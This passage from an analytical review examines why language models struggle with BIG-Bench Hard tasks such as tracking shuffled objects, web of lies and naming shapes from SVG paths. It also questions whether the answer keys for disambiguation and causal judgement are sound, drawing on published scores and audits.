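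A follow-up, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), tested the idea on open models, including Llama 2, Gemma and DeepSeek, whose training is easier to compare. Pretraining on code improved entity tracking. Smaller models often did not follow the requested format or left out some boxes, so their low scores were partly due to how they answered.

Pretraining still helps. When Kim and Schuster trained a pretrained T5 on the boxes task, it became nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. The same network with random starting values learned little beyond answering that a box was empty. When the pretrained T5 was trained on sequences of at most two operations, it still got more than 45% of longer sequences right, so it had learned something that applied beyond its training examples.

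### How tuning changes the lookup

Before a model can update who holds what, it has to find the original holder. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied this step in Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Its questions state which object is in which box, then ask about one box without moving any objects.

Researchers traced the answer to four groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from elsewhere in the text. Some of these heads find the position of the right object, and others use that position to retrieve its name. All three tuned models relied on largely the same circuit of heads.

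Tuning the model on conversations barely changed its accuracy, from 66% to 67%, while tuning on arithmetic raised it to 82%. When the researchers copied activity from the retrieving heads of the arithmetic-tuned models into the original, its accuracy rose to the same level. The arithmetic training had improved an existing lookup rather than replacing it. Training a model to converse therefore needn't improve its ability to find an object, though these results don't show whether the same circuit could handle swaps.

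### What happens when the objects move

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, added moves to the boxes problem and examined the internal workings of ordinary pretrained models. They studied three models, with 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and did most of the detailed analysis on CodeLlama-13B. The models were given no solved examples and had to complete a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

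CodeLlama had gathered information about the box in the question, but there was little sign that it kept an up-to-date record of every box. With such a record, a probe should have been able to read each object's location just before the answer, but the probe got less than 30% of the mentioned objects right, where chance was about 12%. A probe that looked only for the contents of the box in the question reached nearly 90%, where chance was 50%.

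CodeLlama also didn't seem to go through the changes one by one. If it had, earlier contents of the box should have appeared in earlier layers and later contents in later layers, but the probes showed no such order. The model seems to gather the relevant objects in parallel once it reaches the question.

This method needs a way to leave out objects that are no longer there. CodeLlama attaches a kind of "removed" mark to an object, which makes the model less likely to name that object later. But the mark that affects its answer doesn't specify which box the object was removed from. The original boxes data doesn't reveal this flaw because it has only one object of each kind.

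Tang and colleagues used the flaw to predict new errors. If a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, nothing should change. But CodeLlama left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. When the text said to remove an object and later put it in another box, CodeLlama omitted the object 62% of the time, but Llama 3.1 70B did so only 1% of the time. Erasing the mark inside CodeLlama restored the missing object in 66% of the failures like the hat example, which is good evidence that the mark caused them.

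These models worked differently from the ones that Li and colleagues trained. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because each operation in the boxes text includes the object's name, as in "Move the apple", so a model can often find the answer by searching for mentions of the apple. BBH questions describe swaps without naming the balls, as in "Dave and Eve swap", so the model has to work out what both were holding. A method that works on many boxes questions could therefore fail on BBH, although Tang and colleagues didn't test swaps.

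They also found a possible reason why written steps help even when a model has enough layers. CodeLlama carries a more precise mark that links the removal to a particular box, but this mark weakens as more operations follow. Writing down the current contents gives the model a recent statement to work from, so the mark doesn't have to last as long.

### Tracking in stories

Models do much better when the changes come in a simple story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses templates for short narratives in which objects move between places. The task was to say where one object ended up. The easiest narratives had one object and one place, and the hardest shown to people had three of each.

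Forty-eight people took part, but the analysis excluded those who scored below 50% on a given form of the test. When participants had to produce the answer themselves, accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest. Accuracy did not clearly depend on how recently the text had mentioned the object, so the number of things to track seems to have mattered more than how far back the answer was.

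Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100% at every level. Even Pythia 410M reached human-level accuracy when the test compared the probabilities it assigned to a right and a wrong ending. This contradicts the idea that only very large or code-trained models can track anything, but the task is easier than BBH's. If a story names an object whenever it moves, a model may be able to locate it from the latest mention alone.

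The comparison with people is also uneven, because they had up to 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a transformer can consult any earlier word. Kim and Schuster argue that a fair comparison should let people reread the text, and report that they had no trouble with their own boxes task when they could. The result shows that models beat people under time pressure, but not that they would beat people who can take notes and reread the text.

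Drożdż and Heilbron also compared OLMo 2 models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning raised accuracy by up to 52 points when the models had to write an answer. It didn't make them better at choosing between two endings, where the smallest model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. In these stories, tuning mainly taught the models to express what they could already work out. If the same applies to BBH, tuning would make a model better at following swaps only if it taught the model to write them out.

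### Web of lies as tracking a single value

The web of lies task is similar, but the model only has to track whether the current speaker tells the truth. Each new claim either keeps that value or flips it.

The order of the flips doesn't matter. When the first person tells the truth, the last one does too if the number of "lies" claims is even. Kearns's example has two such claims, so its last speaker, Raymond, tells the truth. A network can count claims in a fixed number of layers for a chain of any length, so in theory this task is easier than tracking five objects.

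A chain of claims leaves less room for error than the tracking game, because every claim affects the answer, while the ball in the question moves only twice on average. A model that judges each link correctly 80% of the time scores close to chance on a four-link chain, as calculated earlier. With the same accuracy per move, it would follow two moves in a row 64% of the time. This comparison makes tracking look easier than it is, because a model also has to recognise which swaps it can ignore.

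It is unclear from the scores whether tracking or web of lies is harder. Relative to guessing, zero-shot GPT-4 did better on tracking, but Flan-PaLM did better on web of lies when it was shown solved examples and wrote out its steps. Flan-PaLM may have done better there because web of lies requires writing down only one true-or-false value after each step, while tracking requires the arrangement of three objects, which gives more chances for error.

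*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* tests models on questions where following the chain is no longer enough. Each question asks about three people, and a model must get all three right. In 40 of the 200 questions, every person's status is either true or false, but the text identifies people by their location. OpenAI's o3-mini answered all 40 correctly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 77.5% of them correctly.

The other 160 questions include people whose honesty can't be determined. For example, two people might each say that the other tells the truth, which is consistent with both being honest or both lying. If a third person says that the two are either both honest or both lying, that person must be telling the truth, even though the honesty of the other two remains unknown. On these questions, o3-mini scored 28.8% and Gemini 3.8%, compared with 3.7% for guessing among true, false and unknown. The model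 has to reason about two possibilities at once as well as follow a longer chain.

### The long version of the swapping game

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* keeps the basic swapping game but adds many swaps that cancel out. If Alice and Bob swap and then Bob and Alice swap, each holds the same object as before. Some questions also label a swap, for instance as "Action 1", and later use only that label when the swap is repeated. The model has to find where the label was introduced to know who is swapping.

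A good solver would first remove the swaps that cancel and then track the few that remain. This takes care because two identical swaps don't always cancel. If Alice and Bob swap, then Bob and Claire, then Alice and Bob again, Alice and Claire end up with each other's objects. The two outer swaps would cancel if the middle one involved neither Alice nor Bob.

The models whose answers the researchers examined usually updated who held what after every swap. This method is correct, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 100% of the original BBH tracking questions right when asked to think step by step. But with this method, answers become very long as the number of swaps grows, and each update is another chance to make a mistake. A model that made each update correctly 99% of the time would get through seven swaps without a mistake 93% of the time, but through 100 swaps only 37% of the time.

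In early 2025, o3-mini scored 49.5% on the long version, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 9.0% and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model like o3-mini, scored 6.0%. Of the 12 models tested, only o3-mini did clearly better than the 14.3% expected from guessing among the seven possible answers.

### Running out of space or making a mistake?

Gemini scored only 9.0%, partly because it reached its output limit on a quarter of the questions. Another 66% of its answers were wrong or unreadable for some other reason. Even if it had finished every question and got all the unfinished ones right, it would have scored only 34%.

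Among the replies that didn't hit the output limit, at most 12% (9/75) were correct, which is about what guessing would give. The limit therefore explains part of Gemini's low score, but most of the failures have another cause. Gemini may follow only the swaps that name the person in the question, or it may make a mistake in one of the many updates.

Missing answers probably matter more for DeepSeek R1. If R1 did at least as well as guessing whenever it gave a usable answer, at most about 42% of its replies contained one (its 6.0% score divided by the 14.3% expected from guessing). R1 scored 76.5% on the same suite's object counting task, which also has very long questions, so it could handle long inputs in general. But the paper doesn't report how often R1 failed to finish a reply, and it doesn't separate o3-mini's wrong replies from its unfinished ones.

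Raising the output limit would show how many unfinished replies a model could complete correctly. For the rest, researchers could find the first swap after which the model's written arrangement differs from the true one. This would separate replies that were correct until they ran out of space from those that went wrong earlier, such as at the third swap, and would have failed with any limit.

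## Why is it hard to name a shape from its drawing commands?

Naming a shape in BBH seems to be hard mainly because a model has to keep track of a list of commands, not because the geometry is difficult. Counting lines and arcs is enough to identify eight of the ten shapes usually listed as options. But in published wrong answers, models miscount the sides, repeat one line over and over or overlook that the path returns to its start. The harder version of the task does require geometry, and o3-mini correctly answered 72% of its questions without crossing lines and 33% of those with them.

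### Reading a path

SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format that describes an image as shapes instead of pixels. W3C's *SVG Paths* (2023), a draft from the organisation that sets web standards, defines the syntax of a path, which is a list of drawing commands. BBH questions use these:

- M moves the pen to a point without drawing.
- L draws a straight line from the pen's position to a point.
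- A draws an arc, which is part of a circle or ellipse.

M and L need only the coordinates of a point, but an arc command, A, takes seven numbers. An example on MDN, a reference site for web developers, begins `M 10,30 A 20,20 0,0,1 50,30`. After the A, the two 20s are the radii, the next number is the tilt of the ellipse, the two after that specify which of the possible arcs to draw, and the last pair is the end point. The start and end are 40 units apart, twice the radius, so this arc is half a circle.

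Each BBH question gives a path and asks which shape it draws. The questions in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024), a paper on writing prompts automatically, have ten options: circle, heptagon, hexagon, kite, line, octagon, pentagon, rectangle, sector and triangle. Kearns's maximum of 11 suggests that some questions have an eleventh option.

In the path `M 1,1 L 5,1 L 5,4 L 1,4 L 1,1`, the pen starts at (1, 1) and draws a horizontal line 4 units long to (5, 1). It then draws a vertical line of 3 units to (5, 4), a horizontal one of 4 units to (1, 4) and a vertical one of 3 units back to the start, which closes the path. The four sides alternate between horizontal and vertical, so every corner is a right angle and the shape is a rectangle.

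A tilted rectangle takes more work, because none of its sides is horizontal or vertical. Subtracting a side's start point from its end point gives the side as a pair of numbers (x, y), with length √(x² + y²). For two sides (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂):

- they are at right angles if x₁x₂ + y₁y₂ = 0
- they are parallel if x₁y₂ − y₁x₂ = 0

The table applies these calculations to three shapes that each have four L commands.

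| Shape | Path | Side lengths | Right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | `M 1,1 L 5,1 L 5,4 L 1,4 L 1,1` | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 4 |
| Kite | `M 3,1 L 5,3 L 3,7 L 1,3 L 3,1` | 2.8, 4.5, 4.5, 2.8 | 1 |
| Trapezoid | `M 1,1 L 5,1 L 4,4 L 1,4 L 1,1` | 4, 3.2, 3, 3 | 2 |

Equal sides are opposite each other in a rectangle but adjacent in a kite. This trapezoid has only one pair of parallel sides, the first and the third. Three right angles are enough to identify a rectangle, because the fourth angle must then be a right angle too. One or two are not enough, since the kite has one and the trapezoid has two.

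Most BBH coordinates have two decimal places, and this rounding slightly complicates checking for right angles. The dot product of two perpendicular sides should be 0, but in a tilted rectangle with sides 20 units long, rounding can shift it by up to about 0.45. A solver therefore has to accept results near 0.

### Counting instead of geometry

Few BBH questions should need any of these calculations. With the ten usual options, the commands alone narrow the answer as follows:

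| Drawing commands | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1 L | line |
| 3 L | triangle |
| 4 L | rectangle or kite |
| 5, 6, 7 or 8 L | pentagon, hexagon, heptagon or octagon |
| L and A | sector |
| A only | circle |

Three L commands always mean a triangle, because no other option has three sides. A model could answer these questions correctly by counting the commands and matching the number to a word, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it used the coordinates to locate the corners or check whether the path closes.

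If all ten shapes were equally common, a model that counted perfectly and guessed between rectangle and kite would score 90%. GPT-4 scored 44.8% in the 2023 comparison, so it can't have been using this shortcut reliably. Trouble with angles can't explain a score that low, because even if every answer were a rectangle or a kite, guessing between the two would get about half of them right.

Training can apparently teach a model the counting shortcut, or something equally effective. After Hindsight training on the task's own questions, Flan-T5-large scored 90.3%, almost exactly what perfect counting would give if the shapes were evenly mixed. The match may be a coincidence, but the model could have reached that score without learning any geometry.

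Automatic prompt writing has also led to the shortcut. *SIPDO* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model component to write questions that the current prompt fails on and another to revise the prompt. A revision has to pass the new question and every earlier one before the questions get harder. For geometric shapes, this process produced a prompt with rules for naming a shape from its L and A commands while ignoring M. The rules give both the rectangle and the kite four L commands, so the count alone can't distinguish them.

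### How models lose their place

One of the two model answers in *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025), a paper on combining language models, miscounts a path's drawing commands. The path has one M command and six L commands and returns to its start, so it draws a hexagon. The answer gives the total as six commands instead of seven, and so arrives at five lines and "pentagon". It also miscopies the point (6, 60) as (60, 60), which would have ruined a calculation of lengths or angles but doesn't affect the number of sides.

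Another error is missing that the path is closed. *From Implicit Exploration to Structured Reasoning* (2025) gives an example with the path `M 20,40 L 50,10 L 80,40 L 20,40`, which ends where it began. The model treated it as open, counted two segments and answered "line". A second pass, guided by notes on common mistakes, spotted the repeated point and changed the answer to "triangle". Two segments that meet at an angle don't form a line either, but no answer option describes an open path with a corner.

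Some BBH paths also lift the pen and put it down again. The path in one triangle question from *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* has two L commands, then a second M, then the third L. The second M moves the pen to where it already is, so the drawing doesn't change. A solver can delete it and count three lines. But a model that has learned that M starts a new figure might treat the path as two separate pieces.

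*Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) compares three zero-shot methods on a heptagon question with three such restarts. "Let's think step by step" and a prompt to plan first both led to false statements early on and a wrong answer. In the paper's own method, the model chooses from a list of general approaches, such as breaking a problem into parts, and turns them into a plan for the whole task. Following that plan, the model wrote that the first and last coordinates were the same, so the path was closed, and answered "heptagon".

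*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of Small Language Models with Blueprints and Prompt* (2025) reports a stranger failure by GPT-4o-mini on a heptagon with four restarts. The model first explained correctly what M and L do. It then wrote "Draw a line to (33.15,7.17)" again and again, switched to another point that isn't in the path, and repeated that. A program that extracts answers would find none here because the model never chose a shape, not because of a formatting problem.

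These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. The researchers chose most of them to illustrate a method that fixes the error, and none includes a comparison of accuracy on paths with and without restarts. That comparison would be easy to run, because a program could delete every redundant M without changing the picture.

### A heptagon with six visible corners

The heptagon question that Zhou and colleagues print also has a corner that nobody could see. Its path has seven L commands, and the keyed answer is "heptagon". But one of the seven corners, the point (66.29, 48.90), lies within 0.004 units of the straight line between its neighbours, (53.25, 36.07) and (78.69, 61.09), in a drawing about 45 units high. A person looking at the outline would count six sides and answer "hexagon", which is also one of the options.

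A web browser could show something different again. By default, browsers fill a path with colour but don't draw its outline, and they fill each piece between pen lifts separately. Here the pen lifts after each of the first three lines, so each of those lines is a separate piece with no area. The other four lines form one piece with four visible corners, so the page would show a solid quadrilateral.

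The answer key therefore matches the number of commands but may not describe the picture correctly. On this question, a model would score better by counting L commands than by accurately working out what the drawing looks like. One question doesn't show how common this is, but a short program could search all 250 questions for corners that are almost straight.

### Reading whole drawings

Larger studies of vector graphics use pictures that a model can't identify by counting commands. *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SGP-Bench, whose SVG part has 1,085 drawings with four questions about each. GPT-4o saw the rendered images and wrote the questions, which people then checked. The tested models saw only the code and chose from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

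The table gives some of the scores as percentages. "Whole object" questions ask what the drawing represents, and the other columns cover the colour, shape and number of its parts.

| Model | All questions | Colour | Shape | Number | Whole object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.0 | 81.6 | 64.7 | 58.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 63.3 | 83.2 | 69.6 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
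| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.4 | 89.1 | 75.8 | 58.4 | 50.5 |

Most models did best on colour, which is often written directly in SVG code, and worst on questions about the whole object or its use. This suggests that finding facts in the code was easier for them than combining the parts into a picture. GPT-4o is an exception, with 78.7% on whole objects. It may have an advantage because it wrote the questions, although GPT-4 Turbo did nearly as well on them and GPT-4o mini scored only 39.8%.

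A further test removed the clues that named or coloured parts can provide. Qiu and colleagues made 1,000 SVG programs that draw handwriting-like digits, 100 for each digit, and asked six models which digit each one showed. People recognise the images easily. Guessing would score 10%; five models scored between 10.0% and 11.3%, and GPT-4o scored 13.0%. The programs draw each digit as the outline of a thick stroke, so a 1 is a long thin loop instead of a line, and a model has to tell it from the rounder loop of a 0.

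*VGBench* (Zou, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares SVG with TikZ, a language for scientific illustrations, and Graphviz, which describes diagrams by listing their nodes and the links between them. Without solved examples, GPT-4 answered 54.9% of the SVG questions correctly, 81.0% of the TikZ questions and 84.5% of the Graphviz questions. Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to the higher-level meaning in TikZ and Graphviz code, while SVG consists of basic geometric elements.

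The three question sets differed, though. The SVG questions were about colour, category and use, while the Graphviz questions were about layout, subject area and relations. Human checkers also rejected more than half of the proposed TikZ questions but only about a quarter of the SVG ones, which may have left an easier TikZ set. A fairer comparison would use the same picture in all three formats, with the same question each time.

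Prompting raised GPT-4's SVG score modestly, to 61.6% with three solved examples and 60.0% when it was asked to think step by step. Neither prompt changed its TikZ score by more than a point. On the SVG questions about what an object is, GPT-4 scored 49.4% even with the better prompt.

### What could explain the difficulty?

Splitting numbers into tokens is often suspected of causing the difficulty, but this hasn't been tested directly. A model might receive "57.38" as "57", "." and "38", which could make it harder to copy or compare coordinates. Qiu and colleagues' results offer weak evidence against this as the main cause. They shifted each drawing slightly, or shifted and rotated it, which changed the coordinates throughout the code but not the picture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy went from 67.4% to 67.0% after shifting and to 64.9% after both changes. The particular digits therefore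 mattered little, but the model still had to read numbers in pieces in every version. A direct test would use the same shapes with single-digit coordinates or a letter for each point.

Arithmetic on coordinates is a weaker explanation for the difficulty in BBH, because only rectangles and kites clearly require it. It could matter if models try to calculate lengths and angles when counting would be enough, since each calculation could introduce a mistake. But models can sometimes use the numbers in a drawing very well. Qiu and colleagues showed OpenAI's o1 an image based on an optical illusion, with two orange circles of clearly different sizes. The model misjudged which was larger from the image but answered correctly from the code. This is a single example, though, and comparing two radii is much easier than working out a tilted corner.

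Near-chance performance on handwritten digits is the best evidence that models have difficulty forming a spatial picture. That evidence doesn't apply directly to BBH, where a model can name most shapes without forming one. The published BBH errors look more like failures to keep an accurate record of the path. A model that loses track of one of seven lines would get the answer wrong even if it could picture the rest well.

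Text that pairs raw SVG path commands with the name of the resulting shape may be rare on the web, although SVG itself isn't. To test whether more such data helps, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 55,000 examples built from descriptions of SVG drawings. Its SGP-Bench score rose from 46.5% to 51.4%, still below the 57.4% that the 70-billion-parameter version scored without this training. In another experiment, adding such data to ordinary instruction tuning raised a Llama model's BBH average from 59.5% to 61.2%, but they don't give a separate score for geometric shapes.

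Training on more code in general doesn't seem to be enough. CodeQwen1.5-7B, a code model, scored 30.1% on SGP-Bench's SVG questions, while the general Qwen-1.5-7B scored 37.6%. Training on drawing looks more promising. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to teach open models to write SVG. Models that had produced unrecognisable drawings then drew about as well as leading proprietary ones. But writing SVG from a description is a different skill from recognising what existing SVG draws, and improvement after training doesn't prove that a lack of data caused the original failure.

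Overlapping shape names might also cause errors. A square is a rectangle, and it is also a kite because its neighbouring sides are equal. The heptagon with six visible corners fits two answer options, depending on whether one counts corners or drawing commands. Nobody has measured how many BBH questions these overlaps affect. They can't explain the pentagon and triangle errors above, where the path had only one correct name and the model misread the path.

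### Broken lines and crossing shapes

The version in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* makes counting unreliable in two ways. First, it splits some lines into several segments, which a solver should treat as one line. Adding a stop halfway along the first side of the earlier rectangle gives `M 1,1 L 3,1 L 5,1 L 5,4 L 1,4 L 1,1`. This path has five L commands but still draws a rectangle. A model has to notice that the first two segments run in the same direction, which the parallel test confirms (2 × 0 − 0 × 2 = 0). If such segments count as one line, the seven-command path in *Self-Discover* would count as a hexagon.

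Lines can also cross and create shapes that the commands don't trace directly. The path `M 0,0 L 4,4 L 4,0 L 0,4 L 0,0` has four lines, but it draws a bow tie made of two triangles. The triangles meet at (2, 2), which isn't in the text, so a solver has to work out where y = x meets y = 4 − x.

A drawing with n lines has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of lines that might cross, which is 6 pairs for 4 lines and 190 for 20. The solver must decide whether each pair meets between the lines' ends, then work out which shapes the new corners complete. A person looking at the picture can see most of this at a glance, but a model working from text has to calculate it or somehow represent the picture internally.

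In early 2025, o3-mini scored 72% on the questions without intersections and 33% on those with them. If there were about 100 of each kind, this 39-point gap would be three times the margin of error. Both kinds can contain broken lines, so o3-mini evidently handled those fairly well. Intersections were the larger obstacle, though the scores don't show whether o3-mini missed them, miscalculated them, or found them and then overlooked a shape.

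### What a score below random can mean

DeepSeek R1 scored 1.5% on the same task, where guessing would give 6.2%. On 200 questions, that is three correct answers instead of about 12. Guessing would produce a score that low only once or twice in a thousand tests, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

R1 may have reached its output limit before answering most questions, which is how *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* explains most scores below chance. Checking every pair of lines in writing would use up that limit quickly. If R1's readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, they made up at most about 24% of its replies (its score of 1.5% divided by the 6.2% expected from guessing).

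A model can also score below random by making the same mistake consistently. Suppose it traces every command correctly but never looks for crossings. Whenever a crossing creates an extra shape, it will choose a wrong answer that leaves that shape out. A random guesser would get some of those questions right, so this model would score lower on them despite understanding more of the drawing. This mistake fits R1's score less well, because it wouldn't explain failures on the questions without crossings.

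R1's chance-corrected score of −0.05 looks like ordinary guessing and doesn't show whether its replies were unfinished or consistently mistaken. Reading the replies would distinguish the two. Unfinished replies would break off partway through the calculation, while a consistent mistake would produce complete answers that leave out the same kind of shape each time.

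## Which of the original tasks are still hard, and are their answer keys sound?

In early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 85.2% on the 23 original tasks without seeing any solved examples. It scored below 70% on five of them: disambiguation, translation errors, causal judgement, Dyck languages and movie recommendation. Only the answers to Dyck languages, a task about closing brackets, follow entirely from fixed rules. The answers to the other four depend at least partly on human judgement or taste, and there seems to be no published audit of their keys. The disambiguation and movie keys look doubtful. On causal judgement, the model's own errors seem to explain part of the low score, because it also missed about a third of similar questions on which people mostly agreed.

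### Scores on all 23 tasks

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* includes this run to show how much harder its own tasks are. Gemini was prompted to think step by step and give its final answer in a set format. The table shows its results alongside GPT-4's from the 2023 comparison, which left out the four free-answer tasks. GPT-4's figures for logical deduction and tracking are averages over the three sizes. All scores are percentages.

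| Task | GPT-4, 2023 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disambiguation QA | 40.4 | 42.0 | +1.6 |
| Salient translation error detection | 59.6 | 62.8 | +3.2 |
| Causal judgement | 46.0 | 65.2 | +19.2 |
| Dyck languages | – | 65.2 | – |
| Movie recommendation | 71.6 | 66.4 | −5.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 44.8 | 73.6 | +28.8 |
| Ruin names | 75.6 | 81.2 | +5.6 |
| Word sorting | – | 84.8 | – |
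| Snarks | 86.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| Formal fallacies | 58.8 | 87.6 | +28.8 |
| Logical deduction | 68.9 | 88.0 | +19.1 |
| Sports understanding | 78.8 | 89.6 | +10.8 |
| Date understanding | 69.2 | 92.0 | +22.8 |
| Hyperbaton | 68.8 | 94.8 | +26.0 |
| Web of lies | 51.6 | 94.8 | +43.2 |
| Reasoning about colored objects | 88.4 | 96.8 | +8.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 92.4 | 97.6 | +5.2 |
| Navigate | 86.4 | 97.6 | +11.2 |
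| Object counting | – | 97.6 | – |
| Penguins in a table | 92.5 | 98.6 | +6.1 |
| Temporal sequences | 95.6 | 98.8 | +3.2 |
| Multistep arithmetic | – | 99.6 | – |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 58.3 | 100.0 | +41.7 |

The two runs used different prompts, and GPT-4 was not told to reason in steps, so the score changes don't reflect progress in the models alone. Even so, the set of hard tasks clearly changed. In 2023, GPT-4 scored closest to chance on causal judgement, web of lies, disambiguation and formal fallacies. Gemini did well on web of lies and formal fallacies, where logic settles the answer, but its scores on causal judgement and disambiguation were still among its lowest.

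Scores on disambiguation, translation errors and movie recommendation barely changed. Two equally able models can differ by about 8 points on 250 questions by chance, so none of these three changes is good evidence of progress or decline. The 19-point rise on causal judgement is too large to be explained by chance, but the earlier score was no better than guessing.

Correcting for guessing spreads the scores on the five lowest-scoring tasks further apart. Gemini's corrected score is 0.13 on disambiguation and 0.30 on causal judgement. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information from prompts in a model's parameters, reports that translation errors has six answer options, which gives a corrected score of 0.55. The corrected score for movie recommendation is 0.55 with four options or 0.60 with six. Dyck languages has no options to guess from, so its 65.2% needs little correction.

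These five tasks account for 58% of the marks Gemini lost in the average over tasks. On the other 18 it averaged 92.2%.

Subject matter doesn't explain which tasks stayed hard. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) divides BBH into algorithmic reasoning, language understanding, world knowledge and multilingual tasks, and the five lowest-scoring tasks include at least one from each group. The source of the answers seems to matter more. A program can work out some answers, such as who holds which ball, while others, such as what a typical person would say about blame, have to come from people.

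### Results from 2026

Scores for individual BBH tasks have become rare. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* notes that developers stopped reporting BBH results once leading models passed 90%.

Causal judgement is the only one of the five tasks with a published set of scores from several 2026 models. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models judge their own reliability, includes 15 questions from the task. Claude Opus 4.7 got 80% of them right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus each got 73%, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 each got 67%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 53%.

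The average is 69%, close to Gemini's 65.2% in early 2025. But with only 15 questions per model, one question is worth almost 7 points and the margin of error on each score is about 23 points either way, so the order of the models means very little. The results do suggest that none of the eight had mastered the task. All eight got 12 or fewer right, and a model able to answer 95% of such questions would score that low only about 4% of the time. But if they all answered the same 15 questions, a few disputed ones could have lowered every score.

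For the other four tasks, the early-2025 figures may be the latest broad public zero-shot results. They are a poor guide to the best current models, especially on Dyck languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a fast general-purpose model, not a reasoning model. Later models have improved greatly on problems with checkable answers, so it would be surprising if the best of them still got a third of the bracket questions wrong.

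### What an audit found

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, audited samples from 15 benchmarks, including three BBH tasks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written.

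They checked 200 questions from each BBH task. They removed nine (4.5%) from object counting and found no flaws in navigate or in logical deduction with three objects. These are minimum figures, because the method misses a bad question if every model gives the answer in the key.

In the *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* run, Gemini was marked wrong on only six of the 250 object counting questions. Nine of the questions are flawed, so it must have matched the key on at least three of those. The key's error rate therefore can't simply be added to a model's score.

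After the flawed questions are removed, the remaining mistakes are the models' own. OpenAI's o1 and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none on the three cleaned tasks, while Mistral Small made 75 on 591 questions. Some errors were very basic. For example, GPT-4o correctly listed a set of vegetables that totaled 14, but gave the total as 15.

The audit doesn't cover any of the five tasks on which Gemini scored lowest, so its low error rates may not apply to them. Vendrow and colleagues say the logic questions are clean because programs generated them. Among the 12 benchmarks from outside BBH, the share of bad questions ranged from under 1% for high school mathematics to 59% for questions about photographs.

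Choosing benchmark items because models fail them can also select for wrong labels, since a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. In the half for which corrected labels exist, none of the accepted answers was correct for 32.4% of the images, and those images accounted for about half of the errors made by the five most accurate models.

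BBH's selection probably had a weaker effect of this kind. Suzgun and colleagues selected whole tasks, not single questions, and kept a task only if the average human rater beat the best model. A wrong answer in the key would usually lower the human score too. But this criterion protects less well against a key that reflects an unstated convention if the human raters knew it and the models didn't.

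### Disambiguation: how much doubt is enough?

Gemini lost a mark for calling "they" ambiguous in "Alex told us that they could not meet", although that is a fair reading. Descriptions of the task define ambiguity differently. In the original description, which Kearns reproduces, a sentence is ambiguous if the reader can't infer the reference from the information given, but not if the reference "can be implicitly deduced". *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), a paper on condensing solved examples into short notes, uses a stricter standard, under which the answer is "ambiguous" if logic can't determine the reference. By that standard almost every ordinary pronoun is ambiguous, including the one in the earlier example of the chief and the counselor, where logic rules out neither reading.

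Gemini could resolve pronouns much better than its score of 42.0% suggests. On the 195 pronoun questions that Vendrow and colleagues kept after their audit, it made 22 mistakes, for a score of 89%, or 0.77 after correction for guessing. Those questions come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which each pronoun has two possible referents but only one makes sense. One of them is "I carried the newspaper over my backpack to keep it dry", where "it" is the backpack. The test dates from 2012, so models may have seen some of its questions in training. Even so, a general weakness with pronouns would hardly explain the gap between the corrected scores of 0.77 and 0.13. The option to answer "ambiguous" is a more likely cause, and a slightly different instruction corrected several of Gemini's answers.

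Writing better questions was difficult too. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, researchers wrote 120 new questions, and a second person independently checked each answer. This process led them to modify 25 questions (21%), even though they were working from their own sentences and could discuss every disagreement. The original answer key could easily have a similar share of doubtful answers, but only a direct check would confirm this.

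### Causal judgement: whose answer counts?

A causal judgement question asks what a typical person would say, so the keyed answer can be correct even if a philosopher would reject it. But the key is sound only if a large enough majority of people agree with it, and for some related stories there is no such majority.

MoCa, a collection that partly overlaps with BBH's causal questions, shows how narrow such majorities can be. Each of its 144 short stories, taken from cognitive science papers, went to 25 people, and the majority answer became the key. In one story, Suzy and Billy both arrive in a room at 9 am, as their boss had ordered. A motion detector goes off, as it would have if only one of them had come. When asked whether Billy caused it to go off, fifteen people answered yes and ten answered no.

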